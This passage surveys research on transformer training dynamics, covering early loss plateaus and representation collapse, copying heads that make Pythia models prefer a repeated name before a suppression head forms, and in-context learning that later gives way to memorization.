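The plateau in this experiment was a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in at least one other. With 20 codes per string, the steepest upward curvature was about 560 times as strong as the downward curvature. Successive parameter changes pointed in almost unrelated directions until the transition, when they lined up. A downward path existed throughout the plateau, but its slope was so shallow that training took a long time to follow it.

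### Changing the attention map directly

Attention improves before the loss drops, but this alone doesn't show that slow attention learning causes the plateau. Gopalani and Hu tested this by multiplying the attention scores at the correct positions by a constant $c$ during training. With $c = 10$ from the start, similarity peaked at about 0.6 and only very briefly, the network repeated itself less, and it learned the task sooner. When they started multiplying at step 25, 50 or 75, similarity dropped immediately. With $c$ at 0.5 or 0.2, the network stayed collapsed longer and took much longer to learn the task.

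They also trained new networks with some parts copied from a trained one and kept fixed. With the trained embeddings (the initial vectors) and the trained $W_K$ and $W_Q$, which determine the attention scores, the new network had no significant plateau, and similarity peaked at about 0.45. Adding the trained $W_V$ and $W_O$ lowered the peak to about 0.15. The plateau, the repetition and the collapse all still occurred with a trained feed-forward layer, and with trained embeddings but no trained attention.

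In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the attention test with softmax attention. In one task, the network predicted the next colors of a row of cells, where each cell's next color depended on its current color and those of its two neighbors. With 512 cells in a row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers raised the attention scores for the correct cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps, regardless of the row's length.

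Baherwani and colleagues also tested Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. For several simple skills, they copied attention maps from the first checkpoint that gave the right answer into the checkpoint before it. Replacing the maps of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement between the two checkpoints. This is good evidence that particular skills in language models are delayed until the necessary attention patterns form, though the experiment did not test whether forming them also ends the early repetition.

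The experiments give much weaker evidence about whether collapse itself prolongs the plateau. Better attention reduced collapse and shortened the plateau, so collapse could be only a side effect. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) is mainly about a different training method, but it includes a comparison with ordinary gradient training on an artificial task. The networks trained with ordinary gradients stayed near the constant solution for about as long as those trained with direct feedback alignment, but they didn't fully collapse. At least on that task, collapse did not determine how long the plateau lasted.

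### Repetition when the data have no repeats

A network might repeat itself because it has learned repeats from the training data and exaggerated them. Gopalani and Hu tested this explanation with prefix sums, where each output is the sum of all the inputs so far, modulo 17. For example, the inputs 5, 14, 9, 3 give the outputs 5, 2, 11, 14. No input is a multiple of 17, so neighboring outputs always differ.

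Early in training on this task, the networks used only a few different tokens in each output, although they did not repeat tokens back to back. Repetition frequency does not detect this. An output that alternates between 5 and 2 has a repetition frequency of zero, but its entropy is only 1 bit, compared with 4 bits for 16 different numbers. The entropy of the networks' outputs fell well below that of the correct answers, and average cosine similarity reached about 0.8. Adjacent repeats in the data therefore can't be the general explanation, although they may affect the form of the repetition.

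Gopalani and Hu also tried the opposite case, in which the correct output was the first input repeated 16 times. The loss had no noticeable plateau. Early in training, the networks filled over 90% of positions with whatever token they had produced first, even when that token was wrong. A single training step raised average similarity to about 0.5. They conclude that transformers probably repeat themselves early on because repetitive sequences are easier to learn. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why such sequences are easier.

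### The same phase in language models

Gopalani and Hu tested four Pythia models, with 14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Each model generated eight tokens for each of the 100 science questions. Before training, the average similarity between the last-layer vectors for those tokens was between 0.4 and 0.65. It rose above 0.9 within a few training steps in all four.

The earliest checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, at step 150, also had a high average similarity of about 0.93. By the next checkpoint, at step 600, the similarity had fallen to about 0.43. These checkpoints start too late to show the rise, but they show that the collapse was temporary.

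Repetitive text seems to last longer than the near-parallel vectors. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) shows OLMo-2 7B producing repetitive text at step 1,000 that has little to do with the prompt. The language models in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* also repeated themselves at step 1,000, when 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first" and 71.1% contained it at least twice.

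For this last result, the researchers sampled text at a temperature of 0.3, which turns a 2-to-1 preference between tokens into about 10 to 1, so the text is more repetitive than it would be at a temperature of 1. A model that produces "of the first" is also using the previous word, so its behavior is closer to the word-pair phase than to repeating a single newline. The step numbers also aren't comparable to Pythia's, because these models had seen only 33 million tokens by step 1,000, while Pythia had seen about 2.1 billion.

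### The first phase of representation geometry

Li and colleagues looked for collapse across different texts, while Gopalani and Hu had compared positions within one output. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through OLMo-2 and Pythia checkpoints and recorded the last layer's vector for the final token of each passage. They then calculated how many directions these vectors effectively used. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along direction $i$, the effective number of directions is

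$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

With two directions that each account for half the variance, RankMe is 2. If one accounts for 99%, it is about 1.06.

In both model families, RankMe fell quickly at the start of training, in what Li and colleagues call the "warmup" phase. It then rose two- to threefold as the models' predictions came to match short word sequences in the training data, and later fell again as the models got better at using longer contexts. The loss fell almost steadily throughout, so these phases were not visible in the loss curve. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) also describes an expansion followed by slow compression.

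Vectors can have high cosine similarity and a high RankMe at the same time. Suppose every vector is the sum of one long shared vector and a small difference in a random direction. The cosine similarities will be close to 1, but RankMe can still be high because it is based on variance around the average vector, which leaves out the shared part. An early fall in RankMe therefore adds to the Pythia and OLMo-2 similarity results by showing that the differences between vectors also lie along only a few directions.

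Collapse in these models coincided with a gradual increase in the learning rate. That increase can't be necessary for collapse in general, because Gopalani and Hu's small networks collapsed at a constant learning rate.

Li and colleagues also built a simplified linear model to explain the phases. In their main version, some tokens were more common than others, and the internal vectors had fewer dimensions than the number of tokens. The model learned common tokens first and went through all three phases. When they removed either condition, only the final compression disappeared, and the warmup phase still occurred. Uneven token frequencies and limited dimensions may explain the final compression, but not the initial collapse. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

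The early phase may have lasting effects. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reports evidence that language models acquire much of the uneven geometry of their vectors early in training, when gradients favor certain directions most strongly, and keep it as later updates get smaller. This unevenness is much milder than near-total collapse, so a model can keep some of it after it stops repeating one token.

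### Why does the collapse start?

Gopalani and Hu don't answer this question or explain why attention learns so slowly. Their one clue is that the collapse happened at the attention layer. Vectors entering it were still distinct, while those leaving it quickly became almost parallel and much longer.

Unselective attention could produce similar vectors by averaging. Suppose a softmax head spreads its attention evenly over all the positions so far, and the vectors there are unrelated and equally long. The averages at positions 20 and 21 share 20 vectors, so their cosine similarity is $\sqrt{20/21}$, or about 0.98. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) likewise finds that attention to earlier positions makes tokens' vectors more similar even before training.

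Averaging can't be the full explanation, though, because Gopalani and Hu's networks were not collapsed before training. The network adds the attention output to each token's own vector, which keeps positions distinct as long as that output is small. The rapid growth in vector length suggests that the attention output became large during training before it became selective, but doesn't explain why. The constant solution may be part of the reason, since a large component shared by all positions is one way to produce the same average answer everywhere.

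There is a clearer explanation for why attention learns slowly. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, analyzed a one-layer transformer that decides whether a word contains a particular letter. If $\gamma_i$ is the share of attention on letter $i$ and $\beta_i$ is that letter's output weight, the network's output is $f = \sum_i \beta_i\gamma_i - 1$. Increasing the attention logit $\alpha_i$ for a letter changes the output at the rate

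$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i} = \gamma_i\Big(\beta_i - \sum_j \beta_j\gamma_j\Big)$$

When all the output weights are equal, moving attention from one letter to another makes no difference, so the gradient for attention is zero for every letter. Attention gets a useful gradient only after the output weights begin to differ. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that this network can learn the task if training updates the output weights first, then attention, then the output weights again. It can fail if training updates attention first. They suggest that the same delay may help explain abrupt learning in other transformers.

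Their explanation seems to conflict with Gopalani and Hu's finding that a trained feed-forward layer did not shorten the plateau. If attention can form only after the later layers have learned, starting with one of them already trained should shorten it. But $\beta$ in the simplified model combines the output layer with the attention layer's value matrix, $W_V$, and Gopalani and Hu left $W_V$ untrained in that test, so both results could be right. A more direct test would start with $W_V$ and everything after it trained, leaving only the attention scores to be learned. The order in which the layers learn may also matter less in large models, because with several randomly initialized heads, some may receive a useful gradient from the start.

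*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) proves that token vectors can collapse, repeatedly approaching a single direction set by the value matrix, but the proof assumes a structure that practical transformers are unlikely to have exactly.

Collapse can also be permanent. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* studies transformers that normalize their vectors after each layer's addition, whereas Gopalani and Hu's networks normalize beforehand. In the collapsed runs, the loss stayed near that of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone, and gradients vanished in the collapsed layers, so training could do little to repair them. The study explains why these networks stay collapsed, but not why similarity and loss rise sharply at a particular step.

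## Copying a name before learning to suppress it

Once a language model's attention heads can find earlier words in a text, the model can copy those words, sometimes when it shouldn't. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin studied a period early in training when Pythia models prefer "John" to "Mary" as the next word of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced part of the mistake to a set of attention heads that copy the repeated name, and found a head that later learns to suppress that name. Few overapplication phases have such a detailed causal explanation.

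### A preference for the wrong name

Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of the sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how a finished model, GPT-2 small, does the task using 26 attention heads of seven types. Dahiya and Blondin wanted to know how a model gets to that point. Their main score is the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one:

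$$\text{LD} = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$$

Both logits go through the same softmax, so the logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A value of −0.69 means the model gives "John" twice the probability of "Mary". Accuracy is the share of prompts with a positive logit difference, and guessing would give 50%.

The Pythia model with 160 million parameters (160M) started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and eventually got nearly every prompt right. The 410M model fell to 29.3% at the same step, and the 1B model to 36.3% at step 1,000. Even the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, fell to 42%. Meanwhile, the 160M model's loss on a sample of ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

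The dip recurred in other training runs. Dahiya and Blondin tested nine more 160M models from the PolyPythias collection, each trained with a different random seed, data order or set of starting parameters. All nine fell below chance, with low points between 14.7% and 36.3%. The wording of the prompts doesn't explain the dip, because the original 160M model preferred the correct name in only one of 34 hand-written sentences with varied syntax.

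A person reading the model's output would probably not notice this error. At its low point, the 160M model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. With greedy decoding, it produced neither name on 98.7% of the prompts. The error is in the model's relative preference between the two names, which is visible in a forced choice. It also differs from the token repetition of early training because the preferred name depends on the prompt.

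Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had already followed this task through Pythia's checkpoints in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They reported that performance generally doesn't fall once a model begins to learn a task. This is compatible with the dip, which comes before the models have learned to choose the right name. They also considered circuits (the parts of a model that carry out a task) generally not meaningful at early checkpoints with poor performance, so their analysis would not have covered the dip.

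Some scores that fall during training don't recover. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) reports several tasks on which models got worse over the course of pretraining, so the drop in score alone would not have shown that the name error was temporary.

### Replacing the state at the second mention

In activation patching, also called activation replacement, researchers save a transformer's internal vector at one position while the model processes one prompt, then insert it at the same position while the model processes another. If the output changes, the replaced vector was affecting it.

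Dahiya and Blondin replaced the vectors at the second "John" in a few early layers with those from a prompt in which Alice gave the drink, leaving the words of the original prompt unchanged. At the 160M model's low point, this raised the average logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20, so the correct name scored higher on average. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the difference from +3.79 to −0.33.

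The vectors from the other prompt might have helped by adding information about Alice. To check, the researchers tried random vectors of the same length, which had almost the same effect. The replacement therefore helps by removing information at the second "John". They then made the same random replacement at other positions.

| Replaced position | Change in logit difference at the low point | Change at the end of training |
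|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| First "John" | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| "Mary" | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| Word after the first "John" | −0.82 | −4.45 |

Only the second mention of "John" changes from harmful to helpful during training, which makes sense because a finished model needs it to identify John as the one giving the drink. But the method replaces everything stored at a position, so it can't identify which information was harmful or which part of the network used it.

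### The copying heads

To find the responsible heads, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each attention head separately and selected those whose replacement helped the model predict the correct name. In the 160M model, they selected 21 of 144 heads. They then tested the same heads on prompts with different names and sentence templates, to make sure the heads didn't look harmful only because of the prompts used to select them.

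In the test, replacing each selected head's output with its average over many prompts in which no name was repeated raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. Averaging matters because an output from a single prompt could carry another name, which might compete with "John".

At 160M, this is about as large as the model's whole preference for the wrong name. In the two larger models, it is clearly smaller, so other parts of those networks probably contribute too. (The comparison is rough because the test used different prompts from the main evaluation.)

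A head can favor the repeated name without copying it, for instance by responding to the repetition in some more general way. An attention head collects a value vector from each position it attends to. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the selected heads' value vectors at the first "John" with those from a prompt that had a different name there. In the 160M model, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.3. The other models showed smaller changes in the same directions. This is strong evidence for copying, because the heads' effect shifted toward the substituted name.

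They also compared the 21 heads with 200 other sets of heads from the same layers, matched on properties such as how strongly they attended to the names. On a new set of prompts, replacing the selected heads raised the logit difference by 1.09, while replacing any matched set raised it by at most 0.06. In a separately trained 160M model, replacing the selected heads raised it by 0.319, only slightly more than the 0.316 for the best matched set.

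At least one of the copying heads, head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia 160M, is also a head that Tigges and colleagues identified as a name mover, a type that copies the correct name to the output. It began to act as one after about 4 billion tokens, close to the low point of the dip, and stopped at about 30 billion. In the finished models that Tigges and colleagues studied, other heads direct the name movers to the correct name. Some of the copying heads may therefore be name movers that start working before other heads direct them, although neither study tested this.

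### The suppressing head

Some attention heads suppress copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyzes one in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. They suggested that such heads might form to curb copying learned earlier in training, and that researchers could test this with checkpoints from training.

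To find a suppressing head in each finished Pythia model, Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head whose replacement most reduced the preference for the correct name. In the 160M model, replacing this head lowered the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13. The model still preferred the correct name on 78% of prompts, so the head was important but didn't do the task alone.

They then followed the same head back through the checkpoints. At the end of training, it gave 93% of its attention to the second "John" when the model predicted the next word, and it strongly lowered that name's logit. When accuracy was lowest, the head gave that "John" less than 1% of its attention and had almost no direct effect on the logit. By step 3,000, when accuracy was recovering, the figure had risen to 85%.

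The timing suggests that this head helps end the dip, but many other parts of the network were changing as well. Dahiya and Blondin therefore used a parameter transplant, copying the head's parameters from the finished model into the model at its low point and leaving the rest of that model unchanged. After the transplant, the early model computes the head's output from its own internal vectors, whereas activation replacement inserts a vector already computed in another run.

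| Model | Logit difference at the low point | After the transplant | At the end of training | Share of the total improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | +3.79 | 35.3% |
| 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | +3.09 | 67.9% |
| 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | +3.23 | 40.5% |

Transplanting a single head out of 144 raised the 160M model's accuracy from 31.7% to 68.7%. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads recovered at most 10.7% of the improvement in any of the three models, and made the preference slightly worse in the 160M model. Most of the benefit therefore came from what this particular head had learned. In the 410M model, adding eight heads that promote the correct name raised the recovered share to 88.1%.

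The early head differed from the later one in more than the strength of its output. When the researchers multiplied that output by 16 in the 160M model, accuracy rose only to 36.3%, because the head still had to learn where to attend and what to write.

The transplant shows that the head's later parameters are enough to reverse the error on most prompts, but not that the error would have lasted without this head, since other heads might have learned to suppress the name instead. To find out, a researcher would have to keep the head from developing during training and see whether the dip lasted longer.

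### Timing and rival explanations

Dahiya and Blondin conclude that the dip comes from an imbalance between copying and suppression. Copying is already effective when suppression has barely begun, so nothing removes the support that copying gives the repeated name.

The order is easiest to see in the separately trained 160M model, because it has checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. Its copying heads were already harmful at step 1,800, the first checkpoint in this comparison. Accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. A set of 15 suppressing heads, chosen from the finished model, did not reliably help until step 6,000.

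Another possible cause is that the model notices the matching names and gives them an extra boost. Let $z_{ab}$ be a name's logit, where $a$ is 1 if the name is in the first subject position and 0 otherwise, and $b$ does the same for the second. The extra effect of having the name in both positions is

$$I = z_{11} - z_{10} - z_{01} + z_{00}$$

The second mention adds support for "John", but there is no sign of an extra boost for repetition. Such a boost would make $I$ positive, and $I$ was −1.05 in the 160M model and negative in the others too. At −1.05, if one mention raised a name's logit by 2, two mentions would raise it by about 3 instead of 4.

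The model had information about whether a name was repeated at this stage, but that information did not make it prefer the wrong name. The researchers found a direction in the vectors at the second mention that separated repeated from unrepeated names. Removing it lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 29% rather than raising it, and subtracting four times as much lowered accuracy to 23%.

In the released 160M model, the set of copying heads that was harmful at the low point eventually became helpful. Other studies have also found that heads change roles during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction heads, which continue a sequence by copying what followed it earlier, in three models with about 1 billion active parameters. The early and final sets shared only about a third of their combined members. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025)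 reports that many of the heads that eventually represent the task shown in a prompt start out as induction heads.

### GPT-2 and OLMo

The evidence from other model families is less detailed. Dahiya and Blondin tested two GPT-2 models that a Stanford group had trained independently. At step 1,500, both preferred the repeated name. Replacing the output of the first feed-forward layer with its output for a prompt without repetition raised the logit difference by 1.12 in one model and 1.47 in the other. Replacing the head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect. At the end of training, both replacements strongly reduced the preference for the correct name.

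A different head did the suppressing in each GPT-2 model, so the order in which the computations develop seems more consistent than the choice of head. But the first feed-forward layer does more than detect repetition, and this experiment didn't test whether the early error came from copying heads.

OLMo-1B had an accuracy of 43.7% at the one early checkpoint tested. Replacing the vectors at the second mention raised its logit difference there by only 0.04, from −0.22. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 5.14. The effect reversed direction, as it had in Pythia, but the early effect was too small to explain much of the model's preference for the wrong name.

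### A reversal without a dip

In the Greater-Than task, a model might read a sentence about a war that began in 1723. The sentence breaks off after "17", the first two digits of the year in which the war ended, and the model should continue with a number above 23. The score is the total probability of later years minus the total probability of years that are the same or earlier:

$$\text{GT} = \sum_{v > 23} p(v) - \sum_{v \le 23} p(v)$$

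Dahiya and Blondin replaced the vectors at "23" with those from a prompt with a different starting year. At step 1,000, this improved the score by 0.08 in the 160M model, 0.10 in the 410M model and 0.32 in the 1B model. At the end of training, it reduced the score by 0.67 to 0.74. Information about the starting year therefore lowered the score early in training but raised it later.

The 160M and 1B models were below chance at step 1,000, with accuracies of 32% and 26.7%. The 410M model was already at 55.3%, so its score gave no sign that the starting year was doing harm. Behavioral tests alone can miss this problem, because part of a network can push toward the wrong answer while other parts outweigh it. A model that copied "23" would score badly on this task, but the researchers did not look for copying heads here.

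They also tried a factual task, where the prompt gives the capitals of two countries and then asks for the first capital again. Accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000, then rose to 91.7% by the end of training. A head that later lowered the logit of the wrong capital had almost no effect during the dip. On a subject–verb agreement task, replacing the vectors at a distracting noun had a small positive effect throughout training. So early harm followed by later usefulness is not a general feature of grammar or recall tasks.

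### Changing the training data

Pythia's training data can't show whether the dip depends on how often a model sees sentences like those in the test. Dahiya and Blondin trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia text and replaced 0%, 5%, 15% or 30% of the sequences with examples of the naming task. They tested each model on names that had appeared in those examples and on names that had not. The main runs gave these results.

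| Share of task examples | Lowest accuracy on new names after the start | Final accuracy on new names | Final accuracy on familiar names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | remained below chance | 28.3% | 21.7% |
| 5% | 45.7% | 90.3% | 100% |
| 15% | 46.7% | 91.0% | 100% |
| 30% | no dip seen | 75.7% | 100% |

Without task examples, the model kept favoring the repeated name. With a moderate number, it fell below chance and then recovered, and it did the same with two other random seeds. With 30% task examples, it was already above chance at the first test after the start of training, though it could have dipped and recovered before then. More examples didn't always help, since the 30% model learned the familiar names perfectly but did worse than the 5% and 15% models on new ones.

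The experiment is good evidence that the training data determine whether a model gets past its preference for the repeated name, but weaker evidence about the dip itself, which is much shallower than Pythia's. On 300 prompts, random error has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 50%, so chance could plausibly produce a low point of 45.7%, especially as the lowest of several checkpoints.

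They also built a minimal version of the conflict. Most sequences had three different symbols, and the correct answer was the last one. In a few, the first symbol appeared again at the end, and the correct answer was the middle one. All ten models fell below chance on these exceptions before learning them. With 50 or 100 symbols, chance is only 2% or 1%, so the drops were tiny, but they show that a common copying rule with rare exceptions is enough to produce a dip, much as a large class can temporarily overwhelm a small one.

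Two other small models trained only on web text also developed a mild preference for the repeated name, but neither developed the finished Pythia models' strong preference for the correct name. Ordinary text can therefore produce the first half of the pattern in a small model. It is unclear why these models didn't fully recover, but their size or the amount of training could be responsible.

### Why does copying come first?

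Dahiya and Blondin leave this question open. Suppression may become useful only after the model has started copying, because until then there is nothing to suppress. Or the training data may have determined which the model learned first. McDougall and colleagues suggest that most words are more likely to appear in a text once they have already appeared there. If so, copying would improve many predictions, while the exceptions would be rarer and take longer to learn. Both explanations could be true.

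To separate them, Dahiya and Blondin propose changing the data, or intervening during training to change how copying develops, and then measuring the effect on suppression. Starting with a very small model might keep the compute low. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can solve a symbolic version of the naming task perfectly, while one with a single head cannot. One head takes on an additive role and the other a contrastive one, but the study did not measure when in training these roles develop.

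## Competing strategies and late returns to shallow answers

In the naming task, Pythia models first copied the wrong name and later learned to suppress it. A network can also learn a general strategy first and then lose it to a narrower one that fits the training data better. For example, small transformers can learn to infer the task from the prompt, then switch to relying on memorized training tasks. Large language models change in a less orderly way, and some switch between shallow and general answers many times, even after training on trillions of tokens.

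### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to label an image of a handwritten character, given eight labeled examples in its prompt. Three of the examples belonged to the same class as the new image, so the model could find a match and copy its label. This is in-context learning, because the answer comes from the prompt. But each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the labels instead.

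Either strategy could solve the training task. To tell them apart, the researchers used prompts with two classes whose labels were randomly set to 0 and 1. Memorized labels don't help on this test, and guessing gets 50%. Test accuracy rose, peaked and then slowly declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

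Singh and colleagues suggest that training can replace a strategy that already works because its matching is imperfect. Softmax attention never puts all its weight on the matching examples, so a model that copies their labels might give the right one a probability of 0.99, while memorizing could raise it to 0.999. The loss on that prediction would fall from about 0.010 to 0.001, so the gradient would still favor memorizing even though accuracy wouldn't change.

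Several changes slowed the decline, including more classes, a moderately uneven mix of classes and wider networks. Deeper networks did not consistently help. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline altogether, at least for as long as the researchers trained the networks. The penalty helped when applied to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder, but not when applied only to the attention layers. This fits the idea that the two strategies compete for the network's resources, because other studies have found that feed-forward layers store memorized information.

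Singh and colleagues did not test large language models. They point out that natural language has many rare words and a very uneven word distribution, both of which delay the decline. This might be why nobody had reported it in such models.

### Competitors that share parts

The competition account explains why in-context learning fades, but not why it appears. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) investigated this question in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. Each prompt had two labeled images and a third for the model to label.

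The most useful test swaps the labels. For example, character X might always have label 24 in training and character Y label 25, while the prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. When the model then labels another X, in-context learning gives 25 and memory gives 24. The model mostly used the labels from the prompt early in training and the memorized ones later.

The later strategy used memorized pairs of characters and labels, but only to choose among the labels in the prompt. At the end of training, the model chose the right label 98.7% of the time if that label appeared anywhere in the prompt, even next to the wrong image. When the label was missing, the model did barely better than chance.

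Both strategies depended on the same second-layer heads, which find a label in the prompt and copy it to the output. The first-layer heads, however, changed what they attended to. They initially attended to the previous token, which gave the second layer information about which image each label follows. Later they attended to their own position and no longer passed on that information.

The researchers confirmed this by mixing parameters from different checkpoints. Giving earlier checkpoints the second layer from the end of training hardly changed their behavior, except at the very start of training. Fixing the first layer at its state in a given checkpoint stopped the model from changing strategy after that point. This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from a very small network.

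The shared heads also help explain why in-context learning appears at all. The later strategy develops slowly, building the second layer as it does, and in-context learning can use that layer before the later strategy is complete. In-context learning persisted when the researchers put the exact image to be labeled into the prompt, instead of another image of the same character. This fits the idea that imperfect matches had caused the decline.

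### Better on the training tasks, worse on new ones

Both strategies could get every training example right in the handwriting task, but memorizing has a clear advantage in other tasks. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and each of these had ten states.

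A model can work out the table from the sequence in its prompt. If state $i$ has appeared $n_i$ times and state $j$ followed it $n_{ij}$ times, the estimate is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{1 + n_{ij}}{10 + n_i}$$

If state 3 has appeared ten times and state 7 followed it six times, the estimate is 7/20, or 0.35. This method works equally well for chains that were not in the training set. The model can instead memorize the training chains, check which of them best fit the prompt and average their predictions. Memorizing is more accurate for the training chains, because the model needs only enough evidence to recognize a chain it has learned, but it is less accurate for new ones.

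With 64 training chains, the model learned to rely on counting transitions, then slowly shifted to using memorized chains after about 1,000 steps. Its error on new chains fell and then rose. A weighted mix of four algorithms, two that counted transitions and two that used memorized chains, reproduced the model's predictions almost perfectly. The weights, fitted only on training chains, also predicted how performance on new chains would change.

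A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many training chains before the counting strategy appeared. Extra capacity seems to have made memorizing faster, so a larger model does not always generalize more.

### Trading simplicity for accuracy

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that the general strategy comes first because it is simpler, even when memorizing fits the data better. Each of their prompts was a series of inputs $x$, each a list of eight numbers, with outputs $y = t \cdot x$ plus noise. The task was the list of weights $t$, drawn from a fixed set of $M$ tasks.

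When the task is one of the $M$ tasks, the best possible predictor averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt. When it could be any task, the best predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits weights to the examples and keeps those weights small. The first predictor always has a lower training loss, but its advantage shrinks as $M$ grows.

| Number of training tasks | What the transformers did |
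|---|---|
| a few | went straight to the memorized tasks |
| 16 to 128 | approached ridge regression, then moved to the memorized tasks |
| 362 or more | approached ridge regression and stayed there |

Carroll and colleagues explain this using a result from Bayesian statistics. After $n$ examples, Bayesian inference favors the solution $u$ with the lowest value of

$$n\,\ell(u) + \lambda(u)\ln n$$

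Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. Researchers estimate $\lambda$ by making small random changes to the parameters and measuring how much the loss rises. A simple solution has a low coefficient because many such changes hardly raise its loss.

The loss term grows faster than the complexity term as the number of examples increases, so a simple solution can be the better choice early and a more accurate one later. Suppose memorizing lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises the complexity term's coefficient by 20. Memorizing then becomes the better choice after about 20,000 examples. If it lowers the loss by only 0.001, as it might with more training tasks, the switch takes about 250,000 examples.

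The measurements partly support this theory. The complexity of the memorizing models rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression about where the temporary phase began to appear. Beyond 32 tasks, however, it unexpectedly stopped rising. The theory also predicts that every model will eventually memorize, but transformers trained on many tasks never did in the experiments. Finally, the formula describes Bayesian inference, while these models were trained by gradient descent, which may follow a different rule. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also explains the choice of strategy by a trade-off between loss and complexity.

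Rare classes might be another reason. Carroll and colleagues describe a 2024 model in which in-context learning is more accurate for classes the network has rarely seen, until it has enough examples of them to rely on memory.

### Is the general strategy just unfinished memorization?

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether two separate strategies are needed. They applied kernel regression to the same regression problem. This method compares each new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity, so it cannot develop new internal features, let alone competing circuits, but it still generalized first and memorized later.

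Kernel regression learns the simpler parts of a function before the more complicated ones. At first, the model predicts from the average of the training tasks, whatever the examples in the prompt suggest. (This is close to the constant solution, except that the output still depends on the new input.) It then learns a term that uses the examples. If the training tasks average to zero, its prediction for a new input is roughly

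$$\hat{y} \approx \frac{d}{L + d + 1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i\right)\cdot x_{\text{new}}$$

where $L$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of weights in a task. Turnbull and Simon scaled the inputs so that the sum is, on average, $L/d$ times the true weights. The prediction therefore uses the right weights, shrunk by a factor of $L/(L+d+1)$. With five weights this factor is 0.54 for seven examples and 0.94 for 100. The formula doesn't refer to any particular training task, so it works for new tasks too.

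The later terms depend on finer statistics of the training tasks, such as how skewed they are. The tasks came from a Gaussian distribution, which has no such structure, but any finite sample has some by chance. Learning these details pulls the model's answers toward the nearest training task. In this account, the general solution is the memorizing solution without its later terms, so generalizing is a form of underfitting.

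Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on transformers, each trained on 256 tasks. They varied the tasks' kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. With ordinary Gaussian tasks, the model generalized and then memorized. When they reduced the kurtosis term to 30% of its usual size, memorization began later. When they removed it, the model kept generalizing throughout training. The number of tasks never changed, so it can't alone explain when a model starts to memorize.

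These results show that in-context learning can fade without competition between circuits, but they don't rule out competition in transformers, and the checkpoint-mixing experiments are good evidence that a change in one layer's role caused the shift in the handwriting task. Turnbull and Simon's mathematics covers only linear regression, and it is less obvious how a rule for matching images could be an unfinished version of a list of arbitrary labels.

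### Grammar skills that come and go

Those tasks were artificial. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, trained a language model with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories and tested it throughout training. The model kept most of the word associations it learned. But in all five random seeds, its accuracy on three of eight tests of sentence structure peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed.

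| Test | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
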